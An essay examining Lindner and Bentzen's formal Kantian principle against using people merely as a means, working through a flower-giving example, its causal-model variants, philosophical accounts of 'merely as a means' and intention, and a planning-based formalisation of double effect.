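The original flower case comes out as follows, with the set notation spelled out in words.

```
Action:        give_flowers
Consequences:  alice_happy, celia_happy
Patients:      Bob, Alice, Celia
Equations:     alice_happy := give_flowers
               celia_happy := alice_happy
Effects:       (alice_happy, Alice, +)
               (celia_happy, Celia, +)
Goal set:      celia_happy
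```

With the gift set to true, the equations make both women happy. There are no background variables. Nothing in the list of effects concerns Bob, so the rule makes no demand on his behalf. (Bentzen has a version in which Celia's happiness is good for Bob too, and it leads to the same verdict.)

On Reading 1, the gift treats Alice as a means, because it causes her happiness, which affects her and is a but-for cause of the goal, Celia's happiness. To treat Alice as an end as well, the gift would need a goal that affects her positively. The only goal is Celia's happiness, and the list of effects has no entry that makes it good for Alice, so the gift fails the test for her. It also fails on Reading 2, because anyone who is a means on Reading 1 is a means on Reading 2. The gift passes the test for Celia, because she benefits from the goal.

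For the kinder Bob, Lindner and Bentzen add alice_happy to the goal set. (The caption to their figure names Celia as the added goal, but the model adds Alice.) The equations and effects don't change. Alice is still a means to Celia's happiness, but now one of the goals benefits her and none harms her, so the gift passes on either reading. The two models differ only in that added goal, which the program receives as input. No calculation with the model can determine whether Bob could add a goal merely to pass the test.

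Another Bob might give Alice flowers entirely for her own sake, foreseeing that Celia, who is watching, will be pleased. His goal set contains only Alice's happiness. Reading 1 permits the gift, because Celia's happiness does nothing to bring about Alice's. Reading 2 forbids it, because the gift makes Celia happy and her happiness is not among Bob's goals. Reading 2 would also forbid the kinder Bob's gift if the model included the florist's profit. It therefore requires an agent to have as a goal every benefit he knowingly causes, or at least some benefit to each person his act affects.

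### When Alice's happiness is a side effect

Suppose now that Celia simply loves to see people give each other flowers and pays no attention to how Alice feels. Lindner and Bentzen do not consider this variant. It takes a change to one equation:

```
celia_happy := give_flowers
```

Alice is still happy to get the flowers, and Bob's goal set still contains only Celia's happiness. But if we intervene to make Alice unhappy, Celia stays happy, because the gift alone is enough to please her. Alice's happiness is now a side effect, since it is no longer a but-for cause of the goal. On Reading 1, the gift does not treat Alice as a means, so Bob may give it. On Reading 2, Bob may not give it, because the gift still causes something that affects Alice and therefore treats her as a means.

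Bob cares no more about Alice than he did before, and she gains exactly as much. The only change is how Celia comes to be happy. Someone who thinks Bob does wrong in the original case because of his attitude to Alice should therefore be uncomfortable with Reading 1, which permits the same attitude once Alice's feelings stop being useful.

Reading 1 is supposed to be about use, and Bob still uses Alice even though he no longer uses her happiness. He needs somebody to hand the flowers to, and he relies on her taking part in the scene. Reading 1 misses this because it takes a person into account only through events that affect her, and the only such event for Alice in this model is her own happiness.

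A modeller could get the opposite verdict by adding the entry (give_flowers, Alice, +), on the ground that receiving flowers is itself good for Alice. The gift is a but-for cause of Celia's happiness and now affects Alice directly, so under Reading 1 she counts as a means and the act is forbidden. The new entry is hard to call a mistake, since Lindner and Bentzen list the action itself as affecting somebody in several of their other models. The verdict on Bob would then depend, strangely, on whether Alice benefits from getting flowers or only from being happy about them.

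Lindner and Möllney find something similar in a trolley case. A principle based only on the value of the act itself permits pulling the lever, unless the modeller assigns a negative value to pulling it. They conclude that moral judgment depends on how one models the situation as well as on the principle.

Reading 2 treats the original case and the variant alike, but it doesn't capture Bob's attitude to Alice either, beyond whether some benefit to her is among his goals. Suppose that Alice has no feelings about flowers and accepts them with a polite smile, which is all that Celia needs. If nothing is good or bad for Alice, the list of effects has no entry for her, and she is not a means on either reading. The model then permits the gift, even though Bob uses her and she gets nothing out of it. If the flowers start to make her happy, Reading 2 forbids the gift. This follows from defining a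 means by how an action affects people, which seems only to shift the difficulty of saying what counts as using someone.

### When Celia would have been happy anyway

In a second variant, also not in Lindner and Bentzen's paper, Celia's sister may ring that afternoon with good news. Bob knows about this but can't tell whether she will ring, so he gives Alice the flowers to be on the safe side. The model needs a background variable for the call, and Celia's equation becomes:

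```
celia_happy := alice_happy or sister_calls
```

If the sister doesn't ring, everything works as in the original case and Reading 1 forbids the gift. If she does, Celia will be happy even if we intervene to make Alice unhappy. Alice's happiness is then not a but-for cause of the goal, so on Reading 1 the gift does not treat her as a means, and Bob may give it.

This can't be right as an account of what Bob is doing. He has the same plan and the same reason in both situations, and he expects the flowers to work by pleasing Alice. Whether he uses her as a means shouldn't depend on whether the sister rings, which he can't know when he acts. Reading 2 avoids this problem because its only test is whether the gift makes Alice happy, which it does whoever rings. But that test ignores the connection between her happiness and the goal, so it also forbids the gift in the first variant, where her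 happiness was only a side effect.

Lindner and Bentzen know that the but-for test has this kind of weakness. Their example is an agent who shoots a man already about to die of poison. The man would have died anyway, so the shot is not a but-for cause of his death. They still use the test because it is enough for their own cases, and they refer to Halpern for more sophisticated definitions.

The earlier HERA paper shows that the weakness can also matter when lives are at stake. A boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save the other three passengers by throwing the biggest person overboard. If they do nothing, everyone will drown. Lindner and colleagues find that double effect permits throwing him overboard because the act is not a but-for cause of his death. Throwing him overboard may be permissible, but the reason would have to be that he was going to die anyway, not that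 throwing him into the sea doesn't cause him to drown.

One way to repair the model is to look at combinations of events. No single event is a but-for cause of Celia's happiness when the sister rings, but "Alice is happy or the sister rings" is, because making both parts false leaves Celia unhappy. Lindner and Bentzen make the same observation about the shot and the poison. If a rule counted a person as a means whenever an event affecting her belonged to such a combination, Alice would count as Bob's means. Without limits, though, the rule might also count events that the agent never relied on.

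We could also model only what Bob believes. Lindner and Bentzen intend their models to represent what the agent considers possible, and they hold that an agent uses someone as a means only if he knowingly affects her. If Bob had never heard of the sister, we could leave out her call and restore the original verdict. If he were certain that she would call, he would have no reason to buy flowers for Celia's sake, and we should question whether the goal set is correct. The case is more awkward if he thinks that she might call.

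One could try the 2017 paper's method for handling uncertainty here. It gives each of several models a probability and adds up the probabilities of the models in which an act is permissible. The total is the robot's *belief in permissibility*. Lindner and colleagues apply this to uncertainty about what is good or bad, and leave uncertainty about causes and intentions for later work. If Bob thought there was a 40 per cent chance of the call, his belief in the permissibility of the gift on Reading 1 would be 0.4, but that would not make him 40 per cent innocent of using Alice.

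A simpler repair would be to record the means that Bob intends as well as his goals. The goal set gives only the end of his plan, so the program has to infer the means from what would have happened without them. This works when there is only one route to the goal. When there are two, the equations describe both but don't show which one Bob is relying on. The 2017 intention sets could include the intended means, as Bentzen's hacked vehicle shows, but didn't have to. The drawback of recording them is that the model would depend even more on what somebody has entered about Bob's mind.

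### Amputation, a false promise and an unused talent

Lindner and Bentzen test their definitions on several other cases, most of them from Kant. In one, a man has his leg amputated to survive. The operation harms him and is a but-for cause of his survival, so it treats him as a means. His survival is the goal and benefits him, so the operation also treats him as an end, and he may have it. A strict version of double effect would forbid the operation, because a harm is the means to the good. The 2017 model needed persons for cases like this, because the one who bears the harm also receives the benefit. But the plus and minus signs don't show how large a harm or benefit is, so the model would also permit an amputation to cure a rash.

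They build the amputation model by changing a model of Kant's example of suicide, which they judge impermissible. In the suicide example, the man's goal is his own death. The model does not record his death as a benefit to him because, they reason, a person destroyed by death cannot gain from it.

In the false-promise case, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice, intending to keep the money. Keeping it is his goal, and it harms her. The act treats her as a means on both readings and fails both conditions for treating her as an end. The verdict is surely right, but the model doesn't represent the promise. The equations and effects would be the same if Bob had taken the money from her purse. In the model, the act is wrong because he pursues a goal at her expense, not because he deceives her.

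Other cases concern duties to do good. If Alice is drowning and Bob walks past, he is not using her, so the rule permits it. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a *meritorious principle*, under which an agent should choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Rescuing Alice has a goal that benefits her, while walking past has no goal, so Bob should rescue her. But if the original Bob can either give the flowers or do nothing, he should keep them, even though both women would have enjoyed them, because the rule has already excluded the gift.

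Lindner and Bentzen cannot handle the case of a man who could become a great artist but prefers to be lazy and enjoy life. Kant thought the man had a duty to develop his talent. Neither choice uses anyone in a way the rule forbids, and each has a goal that benefits the man himself, so the meritorious principle does not favour either. One could add an audience that would enjoy his paintings, but Lindner and Bentzen reject this because Kant meant a duty the man owes to himself.

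## Whether an agent's purpose can make a harmless act wrong

Lindner and Bentzen's rule forbids Bob from giving Alice the flowers, although the gift leaves nobody worse off. One could reject this verdict in two ways. Perhaps Bob does not use Alice merely as a means, because Kant's phrase covers fewer cases than the model does. Or perhaps he does, but that is a fault in Bob, and giving the flowers is as permissible for him as for anyone else.

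Whether Bob uses Alice merely as a means may depend on what she knows, which the story leaves out. He might tell her that the flowers are for her and that he hopes to cheer Celia up. He might say nothing and let her assume that he wanted to please her. Or he might lie and say he has been thinking about her all week. His goal set contains only Celia's happiness in every version, so the formal verdict is the same.

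### Could Alice agree to it?

Kant explains the phrase "merely as a means" mainly through the example of someone who borrows money on a false promise. The borrower uses the lender merely as a means because the lender "cannot possibly agree" to this treatment. Many later accounts start from that remark and differ over what kind of agreement is missing.

Onora O'Neill holds that genuine consent requires a real chance to say no. Parfit (2002) quotes her in *What We Could Rationally Will* as saying that coercing or deceiving people rules out their dissent, and so their genuine consent. Christine Korsgaard similarly asks whether the agent's way of acting prevents the other person from choosing whether to contribute to his end. Bob passes this test if he tells Alice his plan, since she can hand the flowers back, but fails it if he lies. The result is less clear if he says nothing, because Alice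 can still stop the plan by refusing the flowers, but she can't refuse to take part in a plan she doesn't know about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on treating persons as means describes a case much like that of the silent Bob. Some young hikers, lost on a mountain, follow a more experienced walker down without letting him notice. They have kept him from choosing whether to help, so on Korsgaard's test they use him merely as a means, which seems harsh. Lina Papadaki's account suggests counting this against them only if he had a right to make that choice. The silent Bob then does wrong only if Alice has a right to know why he is giving her flowers. People don't usually owe each other an explanation of why they give presents, so he probably does nothing wrong. Even lying to someone may not amount to treating them merely as a means. Someone planning a surprise party may have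 to deceive a sister-in-law who can't keep a secret, and few would say that he treats her merely as a means.

Formosa, in *Dignity and Respect*, reads Kant's remark as a condition on the terms on which people deal with each other. Two chess players each want to win, so they can't share that end, but they can share the end of playing chess by the usual rules. They need to share only that end, whatever further purposes each has. The false promiser fails the condition because he and the lender are not engaged in the same transaction. On Formosa's account, Bob's case depends on what a gift is. If giving flowers is just handing them over for someone to enjoy, then Bob and Alice agree on what they are doing, and his purpose regarding Celia is a further one. But one might think a gift implies that the giver wishes the recipient well, much as a promise implies that the speaker means to keep it. In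 that case, Bob is passing off one kind of transaction as another even if he says nothing.

Parfit's reading is more permissive. He takes Kant to mean that we must not treat people in ways they could not *rationally* consent to if they knew the relevant facts. In his example, rescuers can save either your leg or a stranger's life, and you could rationally agree to lose the leg. Alice has much less to put up with. She gets flowers and Celia is happy, so she could rationally agree to the gift, and possibly even to a small lie that came with it. Kleingeld objects in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* (2020) that Kant never permits theft or false promises on the ground that the victim could rationally have consented.

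None of these accounts depends on whether Alice's happiness is one of Bob's goals. The kinder Bob, who wants both women to be happy, could lie to Alice about where he got the money for the flowers, and the original Bob could be completely honest with her. Under tests of possible consent, the kinder Bob may then be acting wrongly and the original Bob permissibly, which is the reverse of Lindner and Bentzen's verdicts.

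Kleingeld's own account does depend on the agent's state of mind, though not on his goals. On her view, an agent uses someone merely as a means if he uses her without making this conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on her actual consent to being used in that way for that end. She argues for the words "as a matter of moral principle" with the case of a genocidal dictator who selects prisoners for lethal experiments. One prisoner, a convinced utilitarian, agrees to the experiment because of its benefits to humanity. The dictator would have used him without his consent, so it would be odd to say that she uses everyone except him merely as a means.

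So Alice's enthusiasm is not enough. Suppose Bob tells her everything and she is delighted to help. He still uses her merely as a means if he would have tricked her had she been less willing, but not if he would have put the flowers in his own kitchen instead. The silent Bob seems to fail this test, because Alice has to know the end she is serving before she can genuinely consent to serve it, although Kleingeld leaves open whether consent must always be explicit. A case from G. A. Cohen makes this look too strict. In it, someone moves, without asking, so that another person's body keeps the light out of her eyes.

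Kleingeld's definition of *use* would also help with the case in which Celia's sister might ring with good news. Kleingeld holds that an agent uses a person if, in his own reasoning, that person serves to promote his end. Bob therefore uses Alice whether or not the sister rings.

### The gangster who pays for his coffee

Parfit explains the word "merely" by comparing two scientists. One runs whichever experiments give the best data, however much pain they cause her animals. The other uses only painless methods, although she knows they are less effective. Both use their animals, but the careful scientist does not use them merely as means, because her concern for them limits what she is willing to do. This is still true on a day when the best method happens to be painless and she gives up no effectiveness by using it. By the same reasoning, the ruthless scientist does not start to respect her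 animals on a day when her experiment happens not to hurt.

The limit need not be very good. In the 1930s, bandits held up a boat on a Chinese river with Parfit's mother aboard. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose which of her two rings they would take. Parfit thinks that even if they acted wrongly, they did not treat her merely as a means.

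So we would have to know what Bob would do if things were different. Suppose that seeing Alice fall into a fountain would cheer Celia just as much. Imagine two versions of Bob, one who would push Alice in and one who would bake Celia a cake instead. On Parfit's account, only the Bob who would push Alice treats her merely as a means, and he does so even when he is handing her roses. Both have Celia's happiness as their only goal when they give the flowers, so Lindner and Bentzen's model classifies both acts the same way.

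One may worry that Parfit lets people off too easily. The Stanford entry describes a false promiser who would not have made his promise if it were likely to bankrupt the lender. Because of this scruple, he apparently does not treat the lender merely as a means on Parfit's account, even though the false promiser is Kant's standard example of someone who does. According to *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013), Parfit later extended the principle to anyone who comes close to treating a person merely as a means, in order to cover people who give others only minimal weight.

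Parfit would not conclude that it is wrong for Bob to give Alice flowers, even if Bob is the sort of man who would push her into a fountain. His example is a gangster who regards most people as tools and would injure them whenever it benefited him. When the gangster buys a cup of coffee, he treats the seller as he would treat a vending machine, and he pays her only because robbing her isn't worth the trouble. Parfit, who used the case again in *On What Matters* (2011), thinks that the gangster treats the seller merely as a means, and that his attitude is wrong but paying her is not.

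Parfit first tried a revised principle, on which the attitude is always wrong but an act is wrong only if it treats someone merely as a means and also harms her without her consent. He then found this still too strong. Suppose the gangster can save his child from a malfunctioning machine only by bruising a stranger's leg. Anyone else would be allowed to do it, and it seems absurd that he should have to let the child die because he thinks of the stranger as a tool. In the 2002 lectures, Parfit therefore applies the prohibition only to attitudes. He judges harmful acts instead by whether the harm is necessary for some good aim and in proportion to it. *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* describes a later version that again covers acts, but only those likely to harm the person. On any of these versions, Bob may give the flowers.

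People disagree about whether someone can be wronged without being harmed. In an example from the Stanford entry, an elderly salesman threatens to tell the office that his manager is a lesbian unless she gives him the latest sales leads. Nearly everyone there already knows, and company policy entitles him to the leads. She takes the threat for an ill-judged joke and hands them over. She is not harmed, yet some people think he has wronged her. Others, following T. M. Scanlon, reply that he has only revealed a faulty attitude. The threat is at least something he does to her, as a lie to Alice would be something done to Alice. It is harder to see how Bob could wrong Alice just by lacking a goal, if he neither threatens nor deceives her.

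Kleingeld discusses a case closer to Bob's. A man who wants to be famous roams the parks looking for unconscious joggers to resuscitate, and he finds one and saves her life. On Kleingeld's account, he uses the jogger merely as a means, since he doesn't make his use of her conditional on her consent, and she is in no position to give it. Kleingeld argues that resuscitating the jogger is still permissible, although the man's maxim, the general principle behind his decision, is not. She compares him to Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children the correct price only because it is good for business.

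The silent Bob fits this pattern, since he reasons as he should not but his outward act is fine. His case differs in one way. The rescue and the honest price are plausibly morally required, while giving Alice flowers is optional. Bob can therefore avoid acting on a bad maxim by staying at home, whereas the would-be hero can avoid it only by rescuing the jogger for a better reason. But a gift does not become forbidden because it is optional. If Kleingeld is right, Lindner and Bentzen use a single verdict where they need two, one on Bob's reasoning and one on his outward act.

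### The taxi driver and the attacker

Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that their rule is demanding and give two examples. Under the rule, someone who takes a taxi must also have the goal that the driver earns money, and someone who defends herself against a would-be murderer must also have the goal that he stays out of jail.

Hardly any passenger meets this condition. She may pay because she has to or because she owes the money, but she would not feel that her trip had failed if the driver let her go without paying. The florist and almost anyone else who sells things are in the same position as the driver. A rule that condemns most shopping is probably mistaken, especially since Kant held that an employer may use a servant who has agreed to the contract.

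In the attacker case, it seems a lot to ask that someone being strangled should also aim to benefit the strangler, for instance by keeping him out of jail. The rule also asks too little of her, because it requires only that some goal of hers benefit him and none harm him. She could break both his arms when a shove would stop him and still satisfy the rule, provided that she sincerely wanted to keep him out of jail and that breaking his arms was not itself a goal.

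Lindner and Bentzen could reply that their condition is easy to meet, because a decent person is glad for the driver to earn a living. But being glad about a result is different from acting to bring it about. Their motivating idea is that it is wrong to use people without considering how it affects them. That idea is attractive, but it does not require making the effect on each person a goal, since one can also consider people by being prepared to stop if the act would harm them.

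Kant's wording supports this weaker rule. Kleingeld quotes him as holding that a rational being must serve in every maxim as a "limiting condition" on the agent's other ends. Under the weaker rule, Bob may use Alice as long as he would change or drop his plan rather than treat her in a way he shouldn't. To decide whether Bob meets this condition, Kleingeld would ask what he would do if Alice refused, and Parfit would ask what he would do if the plan were going to hurt her.

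The taxi passenger passes easily, if she wouldn't force the driver to take her or run off without paying. A victim who hits her attacker does so without his consent, so consent can't be the limit in that case. One answer is that the victim usually doesn't use him. In the Stanford entry's example, an usher pushes a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony. The usher has no use for the spectator, who is simply in the way, and a victim likewise has no use for her attacker. Lindner and Bentzen count the attacker as a means because the blow affects him and brings about her survival, which is a reason to doubt their definition of a means. Sometimes a victim does use an attacker, for example by shoving one mugger into another. Formosa's answer, which also covers these cases, is that the attacker has forced violent terms on the encounter and so has no valid complaint when the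 victim acts on them.

Bob passes the weaker rule if he would throw the lilies away on learning that they give Alice asthma, or take them back if she said that she didn't want to be part of a performance. Nothing in the story suggests that he wouldn't. But the weaker rule can also be stricter than Lindner and Bentzen's. A different Bob might sincerely want both Alice and Celia to be happy, but be willing to lock Alice in the room if she tried to leave before Celia arrived. Lindner and Bentzen permit his gift because Alice's happiness is in the goal set, while the weaker rule counts against him.

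A modeller could add such limits by listing, for each action, the circumstances in which the agent would call it off. But those circumstances may never arise, so Bob may have an excellent limit that no one ever observes. Parfit imagines that you can save your own life by destroying one of a bystander's fingers, and could also save yourself from paralysis by destroying a second. In his example, you would accept paralysis to spare the second finger. Parfit thinks this willingness is what matters, even if the threat of paralysis goes away or never existed.

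### Does Bob have to look inward?

So far the dispute has been about what counts as using someone merely as a means. Judith Jarvis Thomson and Scanlon question more generally whether an agent's purposes affect whether an act is permissible at all.

*Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect* (Frugé, 2019) quotes at length Thomson's example of a patient in such pain that death would be better for her. Only a lethal dose of morphine will relieve the pain. On the usual version of double effect, a doctor may inject the drug to relieve the pain, foreseeing the death, but may not inject it to cause the death. If the only doctor available would inject it to cause the death, or can't work out which of the two she intends, she may not proceed, and the patient has to go on suffering. Thomson thinks this can't be right, because the patient needs the same thing whichever doctor is on duty.

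Bob could be in the doctor's position. Alice has had a miserable week, and he is standing at her door with a bunch of tulips. He examines his motives and finds that he cares only about Celia. If Lindner and Bentzen are right, he should take the tulips home. That would protect Alice from being used, but she would lose the one nice thing that was going to happen to her. Bob can't avoid this by resolving to care about her, because people can't usually decide on the spot what to want for its own sake.

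In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon explains what has gone wrong in such cases by distinguishing two uses of a moral principle. We can use it when deciding what to do, to find out which considerations count for and against an act, or afterwards, to assess whether the agent gave those considerations their proper weight. When Bob decides, the relevant facts are that Alice likes tulips, that Celia will be pleased, and perhaps that the pollen will set off somebody's hay fever. His purpose shows which of these facts moved him, which matters when we judge Bob, but it is not itself a consideration for or against the act. James Rachels likewise concludes that an impure heart cannot "make a right act wrong".

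Purposes can still matter indirectly. If Bob wants Alice to be happy only until Celia goes home, he may be careless about what happens to Alice afterwards, and a friend might reasonably warn her about him. Scanlon accepts that an intention can be relevant because it helps us predict what the agent will do. But then the objection is to Bob's likely later conduct, and it no longer applies if he is going to behave well.

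Frances Kamm argues for the same conclusion about the doctor in a way that relies less on a direct reaction to the case. A doctor may relieve pain while foreseeing that the drug will kill, when death is the lesser evil for the patient. A doctor may also deliberately cause a lesser evil as a means to a patient's greater good, such as temporary pain to prevent a permanent coma. If death is the lesser evil for this patient, it should count like any other lesser evil, so a doctor may also deliberately cause death as a means of ending the pain. Defenders of double effect will probably reject the claim that death is like other evils. Frugé notes that the argument is weaker for bombing, where the people harmed are not the people who benefit. Bob doesn't need an argument this strong, because the means he has to defend isn't an evil for Alice at all.

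Defenders of double effect can still hold that an agent's purpose affects whether an act is wrong. Ralph Wedgwood holds that there is normally a stronger reason against an act when a bad state of affairs is an intended effect than when it is a side effect, because the agent is more closely involved in what he intends. On this view, intention affects the strength of the reasons, so it is relevant to deciding what to do. One can also reply to Scanlon that people usually decide on a plan, not a single movement. The terror bomber's plan commits him to finding another school if the first one is empty. He can see that this is a bad plan without introspection, by asking what it would require him to do next.

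These seem to me the best replies to Thomson's argument, but neither gives Lindner and Bentzen what they need. Wedgwood's principle strengthens the case against *bad* intended effects. If it were extended to good effects, it would presumably strengthen the case for the gift, since Bob intends Alice's happiness as a means. The point about plans does not help much either, because if the tulips left Alice unmoved, Bob's plan would lead him to try chocolates.

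### Permission from a better Bob

William FitzPatrick defends double effect while conceding that the actual agent's intentions do not settle whether an act is permissible. On his proposal, as Frugé sets it out, an act is permissible if there is an adequate justification for it. A justification is adequate only if a good, well-informed agent could act on it without acting badly, and an agent who intends serious harm to innocent people normally acts badly. The end must also be worthy enough, and the act must still meet other conditions, such as proportion.

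Suppose a pilot bombs a munitions factory because he wants the civilians nearby to die. FitzPatrick argues that the mission is still permissible, because a good pilot could fly it to destroy the factory. The pilot's character is a separate question. By the same reasoning, Thomson's doctor may give the injection, because another doctor could give it to relieve the pain. But bombing a school to break the enemy's morale is forbidden whoever does it, because the justification depends on the children's deaths.

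The proposal handles the flowers case well. The kinder Bob is a possible agent with a good reason for giving the flowers, so the original Bob may give them too. His own purpose then affects only what we think of him.

Frugé objects that the proposal can be reversed. If a possible good intention is enough to make an act permissible, then a possible bad one should be enough to make it impermissible. The same bombing could be done with either intention, so the two principles together imply that it is both permissible and impermissible. FitzPatrick must therefore explain why possible good intentions take priority. The reason can't be that they are closer to reality, since the murderous pilot's actual intention is the bad one. And if a justification is a set of reasons on which a good agent could act well, there also seem to be "anti-justifications", on which a bad agent could act badly. Frugé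 doubts that there is any moral ground for counting only the justifications.

This argument is ingenious, but there does seem to be such a ground. Surgeons who remove an inflamed appendix foresee that the patient will be in pain, and a sadist could perform the same operation for the sake of that pain. On the reversed principle, that possibility would make appendectomies impermissible, and most dentistry would be impermissible for similar reasons. But an act needs only one adequate justification to be permissible, even if someone could also do it for a terrible reason. Frugé is right that FitzPatrick needs to explain the asymmetry, but the reversed principle is so implausible on its own that the contradiction is weak evidence against FitzPatrick's view.

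### What a program would check

Lindner and Bentzen would have a program check the goal set as well as the effects. On the views of Thomson, Scanlon and Parfit, a program that tests permissibility can ignore the agent's own goals, but it would need other information that the Kantian model lacks. To apply Parfit's principle about harm, it would need to know the size of each harm, whether the person consented, and whether a less harmful act would have been enough. The principle also refers to "some good aim", so the program would still have to look for an aim that the act serves, whether or not it is the agent's. The check would be quick for the flowers, since they harm nobody.

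FitzPatrick's proposal suggests a different procedure, searching through the goal sets that an agent *could* have had. The flower model has two consequences, so there are three possible non-empty goal sets: Alice's happiness, Celia's happiness, or both. Reading 1 counts a person as a means only if something affecting her helps to cause a goal. The search has to leave out the empty set because, on this reading, an act with no goals uses nobody. On Reading 1 the gift passes unless Celia's happiness is the only goal. On Reading 2, which counts everyone the act affects, it passes only if the goals include both women's happiness. At least one goal set passes on each reading, so the program permits the gift. In the false-promise model the only consequence is that Bob keeps Alice's money, and no goal set makes the false promise acceptable.

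Such a search would permit too much with the model as it stands. Suppose Bob steals Alice's bicycle to get to Celia's house, and Alice has a healthy walk home. A possible Bob has her exercise as one of his goals. The theft harms Alice, but none of this Bob's goals does, so the theft is permitted. Lindner and Bentzen's rule already permits the theft if the thief really has this goal, and the search would permit it whatever the thief's actual goals. To rule out even the thief who has this goal, the program would have to weigh the loss of a bicycle against the benefit of a walk, which it can't do because the model marks effects only with a plus or minus sign.

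On Kleingeld's account, the program should produce two outputs, one about the outward act and one about the agent's reasoning. The first doesn't depend on the agent's purposes. For the second, the program needs information about whom the agent is using and whether he would stop if they refused. It could then report that the silent Bob may give the flowers but should not be thinking about Alice as he does.

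The choice between these designs also matters when the program itself decides what to do. Suppose a care robot could bring flowers to a resident, but its only goal is to please her visiting daughter. Under Lindner and Bentzen's rule, it leaves the flowers at reception and the resident goes without, much like Thomson's patient. Bob and the doctor can't change what they want at will, but the robot's designers can add the resident's happiness to its goal set in a few seconds. If that addition doesn't change anything the robot does, however, it satisfies the rule without doing the resident any good.

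## How to judge a plan made of several actions

Bob has to buy flowers before he can give them to Alice, and a care robot with the same task might need dozens of steps. The Kantian model applies to one action at a time. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) shows how to judge a whole plan. It formalizes six principles, including utilitarianism and double effect, but not the Kantian rule, so Bob's plan still has to be worked out under that rule.

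### Why one action at a time is not enough

Buying the flowers costs Bob money and does not yet please anybody. A utilitarian who judged the purchase by itself would forbid it, and Bob would never give the flowers. Lindner and colleagues make the general point that an action may lower utility for a while and still be a necessary step towards a much better result.

Judging the steps separately can also be too lenient. Suppose lilies give Alice asthma attacks only when her window is shut. Bringing her lilies and shutting her window would each be harmless alone, but a plan that does both gives her an attack. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) states the general principle that the value of a plan need not equal the sum of the values its actions would have had alone. The order of the actions can matter too. If Bob wants to surprise Alice with flowers, he has to ask her to close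 her eyes before he brings them out.

We also cannot tell ends from means by looking at one step of a plan. When Bob leaves the florist's with tulips, he could be taking them to Alice, to Celia or to a grave.

### What a planning task contains

Automated planning is the branch of AI that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a desired one. The input is a *planning task*, which consists of variables, actions, an initial state and a goal condition.

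Each variable has a finite list of possible values. A *fact* is a variable together with one of its values, such as the lever being on the left, and a *state* gives every variable a value. An action has a precondition, which must hold for the action to happen, and effects, which change some of the variables. Effects can be conditional, so that pulling a lever moves it right if it was on the left, and left if it was on the right. Some actions are outside events rather than the agent's own, and these happen at fixed times if their preconditions hold. The goal condition lists the facts that must be true at the end. A *plan* is a sequence of the agent's actions that leads to a state where all those facts are true, and each action must be possible when its turn comes.

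In the ordinary trolley case, the bystander's only action is to pull the lever. An outside event moves the trolley onto one of the tracks at time 1 and makes it hit whoever is on that track at time 2. The goal condition is that the five people are alive.

To judge plans morally, Lindner and colleagues assign a utility to each of the agent's actions and each fact. The five people's survival counts 5 and their deaths −5, while the one man's survival counts 1 and his death −1. An action's utility can differ from that of its effects, since some principles treat an action as good or bad in itself. A plan's value is the sum of the utilities of all the facts in its final state.

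Lindner and colleagues do not discuss the flower case in this paper, but it fits their framework easily. Let each woman's happiness have a utility of 1 and everything else, including both of Bob's actions, a utility of 0.

```
Initial state:  nobody has flowers, neither woman is happy

Bob's actions:  buy             effect: Bob has flowers
                give            needs:  Bob has flowers
                                effect: Alice has flowers, Bob has none

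Events:         Alice reacts    (time 2)
                                needs:  Alice has flowers
                                effect: Alice is happy
                Celia notices   (time 3)
                                needs:  Alice is happy
                                effect: Celia is happy

Goal condition: Celia is happy
Plan:           buy (time 0), give (time 1)
```

The women's reactions are outside events because Bob can't perform them himself. Once he has handed over the flowers, the rest happens without further action from him. In the final state both women are happy, and the total utility is 2.

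### Deleting an effect to find the means

The plan lists Bob's actions but doesn't mark which of their results are means. To find those, Lindner and colleagues delete an effect and run the plan again. A fact is a *means* to a goal fact if the original plan achieves the goal fact but no longer does so once we delete the first fact from the effects of some of the actions or events. The second run skips any action whose precondition no longer holds. Without this rule, a deletion would often make the plan impossible to carry out, and we couldn't tell what its outcome would be.

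In the flower example, we delete "Alice is happy" from the effects of her reaction. Bob still buys the flowers and gives them to her, but Celia has nothing to notice, so the plan fails to reach its goal. Alice's happiness is therefore a means. If we add the florist's profit as an effect of buying the flowers and then delete it, Celia is still happy, so the profit is a side effect.

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) sketch a definition that relies on the order of actions instead. One effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of one action in the plan and a later action produces the other effect. Lindner and colleagues give a counterexample in a workshop version of their paper. A robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves first Bob and then Alice. Bob's wanting tea is a precondition of serving him,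 and the robot serves Alice later, so by this definition his wanting tea would be a means to Alice getting hers. But if we delete Bob's wanting tea and run the plan again, the robot skips him and Alice still gets her tea.

When a plan produces the same fact more than once, we also have to decide which occurrences to delete. Suppose the plan is to switch on a lamp and light a candle so that somebody can see an object in the room. Both actions light the room. We need to delete this effect from both, because if we delete it from only one, the object stays visible and light seems to have nothing to do with seeing it.

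A rule that always deletes every occurrence of a fact would fail for a toggle switch. If a plan presses the switch twice, the light ends up as it started. Deleting both presses gives the same result, but deleting only one changes it. Lindner and colleagues therefore consider deleting each subset of the occurrences, and count the fact as a means if any of these deletions makes the goal fail.

It is debatable whether the pressing should count as a means here. If the light was off and the goal is for it to be off, pressing the switch twice has the same result as leaving it alone, because the second press only undoes the first. But Lindner and colleagues want to use the definition to detect harmful means, and for that purpose it may be better to find too many than too few.

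Trying subsets also helps if Bob brings flowers and chocolates, either of which would have made Alice happy. It doesn't help if Celia's sister rings with good news, because the call would make Celia happy even if we deleted Alice's happiness wherever it occurs. The definition then wrongly excludes Alice's happiness as a means, just as the but-for test did in the causal model.

### Double effect for plans

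Lindner and colleagues adapt the five conditions of the 2017 HERA version to plans. They replace the intention set with the goal condition and use the deletion test to find the harmful means. A plan is permissible if it meets all five conditions.

1. No action in the plan has a negative utility.
2. At least one fact in the goal condition has a positive utility.
3. No fact in the goal condition has a negative utility.
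4. No fact with a negative utility in the final state is a means to a goal fact.
5. The utilities of all the facts in the final state add up to more than zero.

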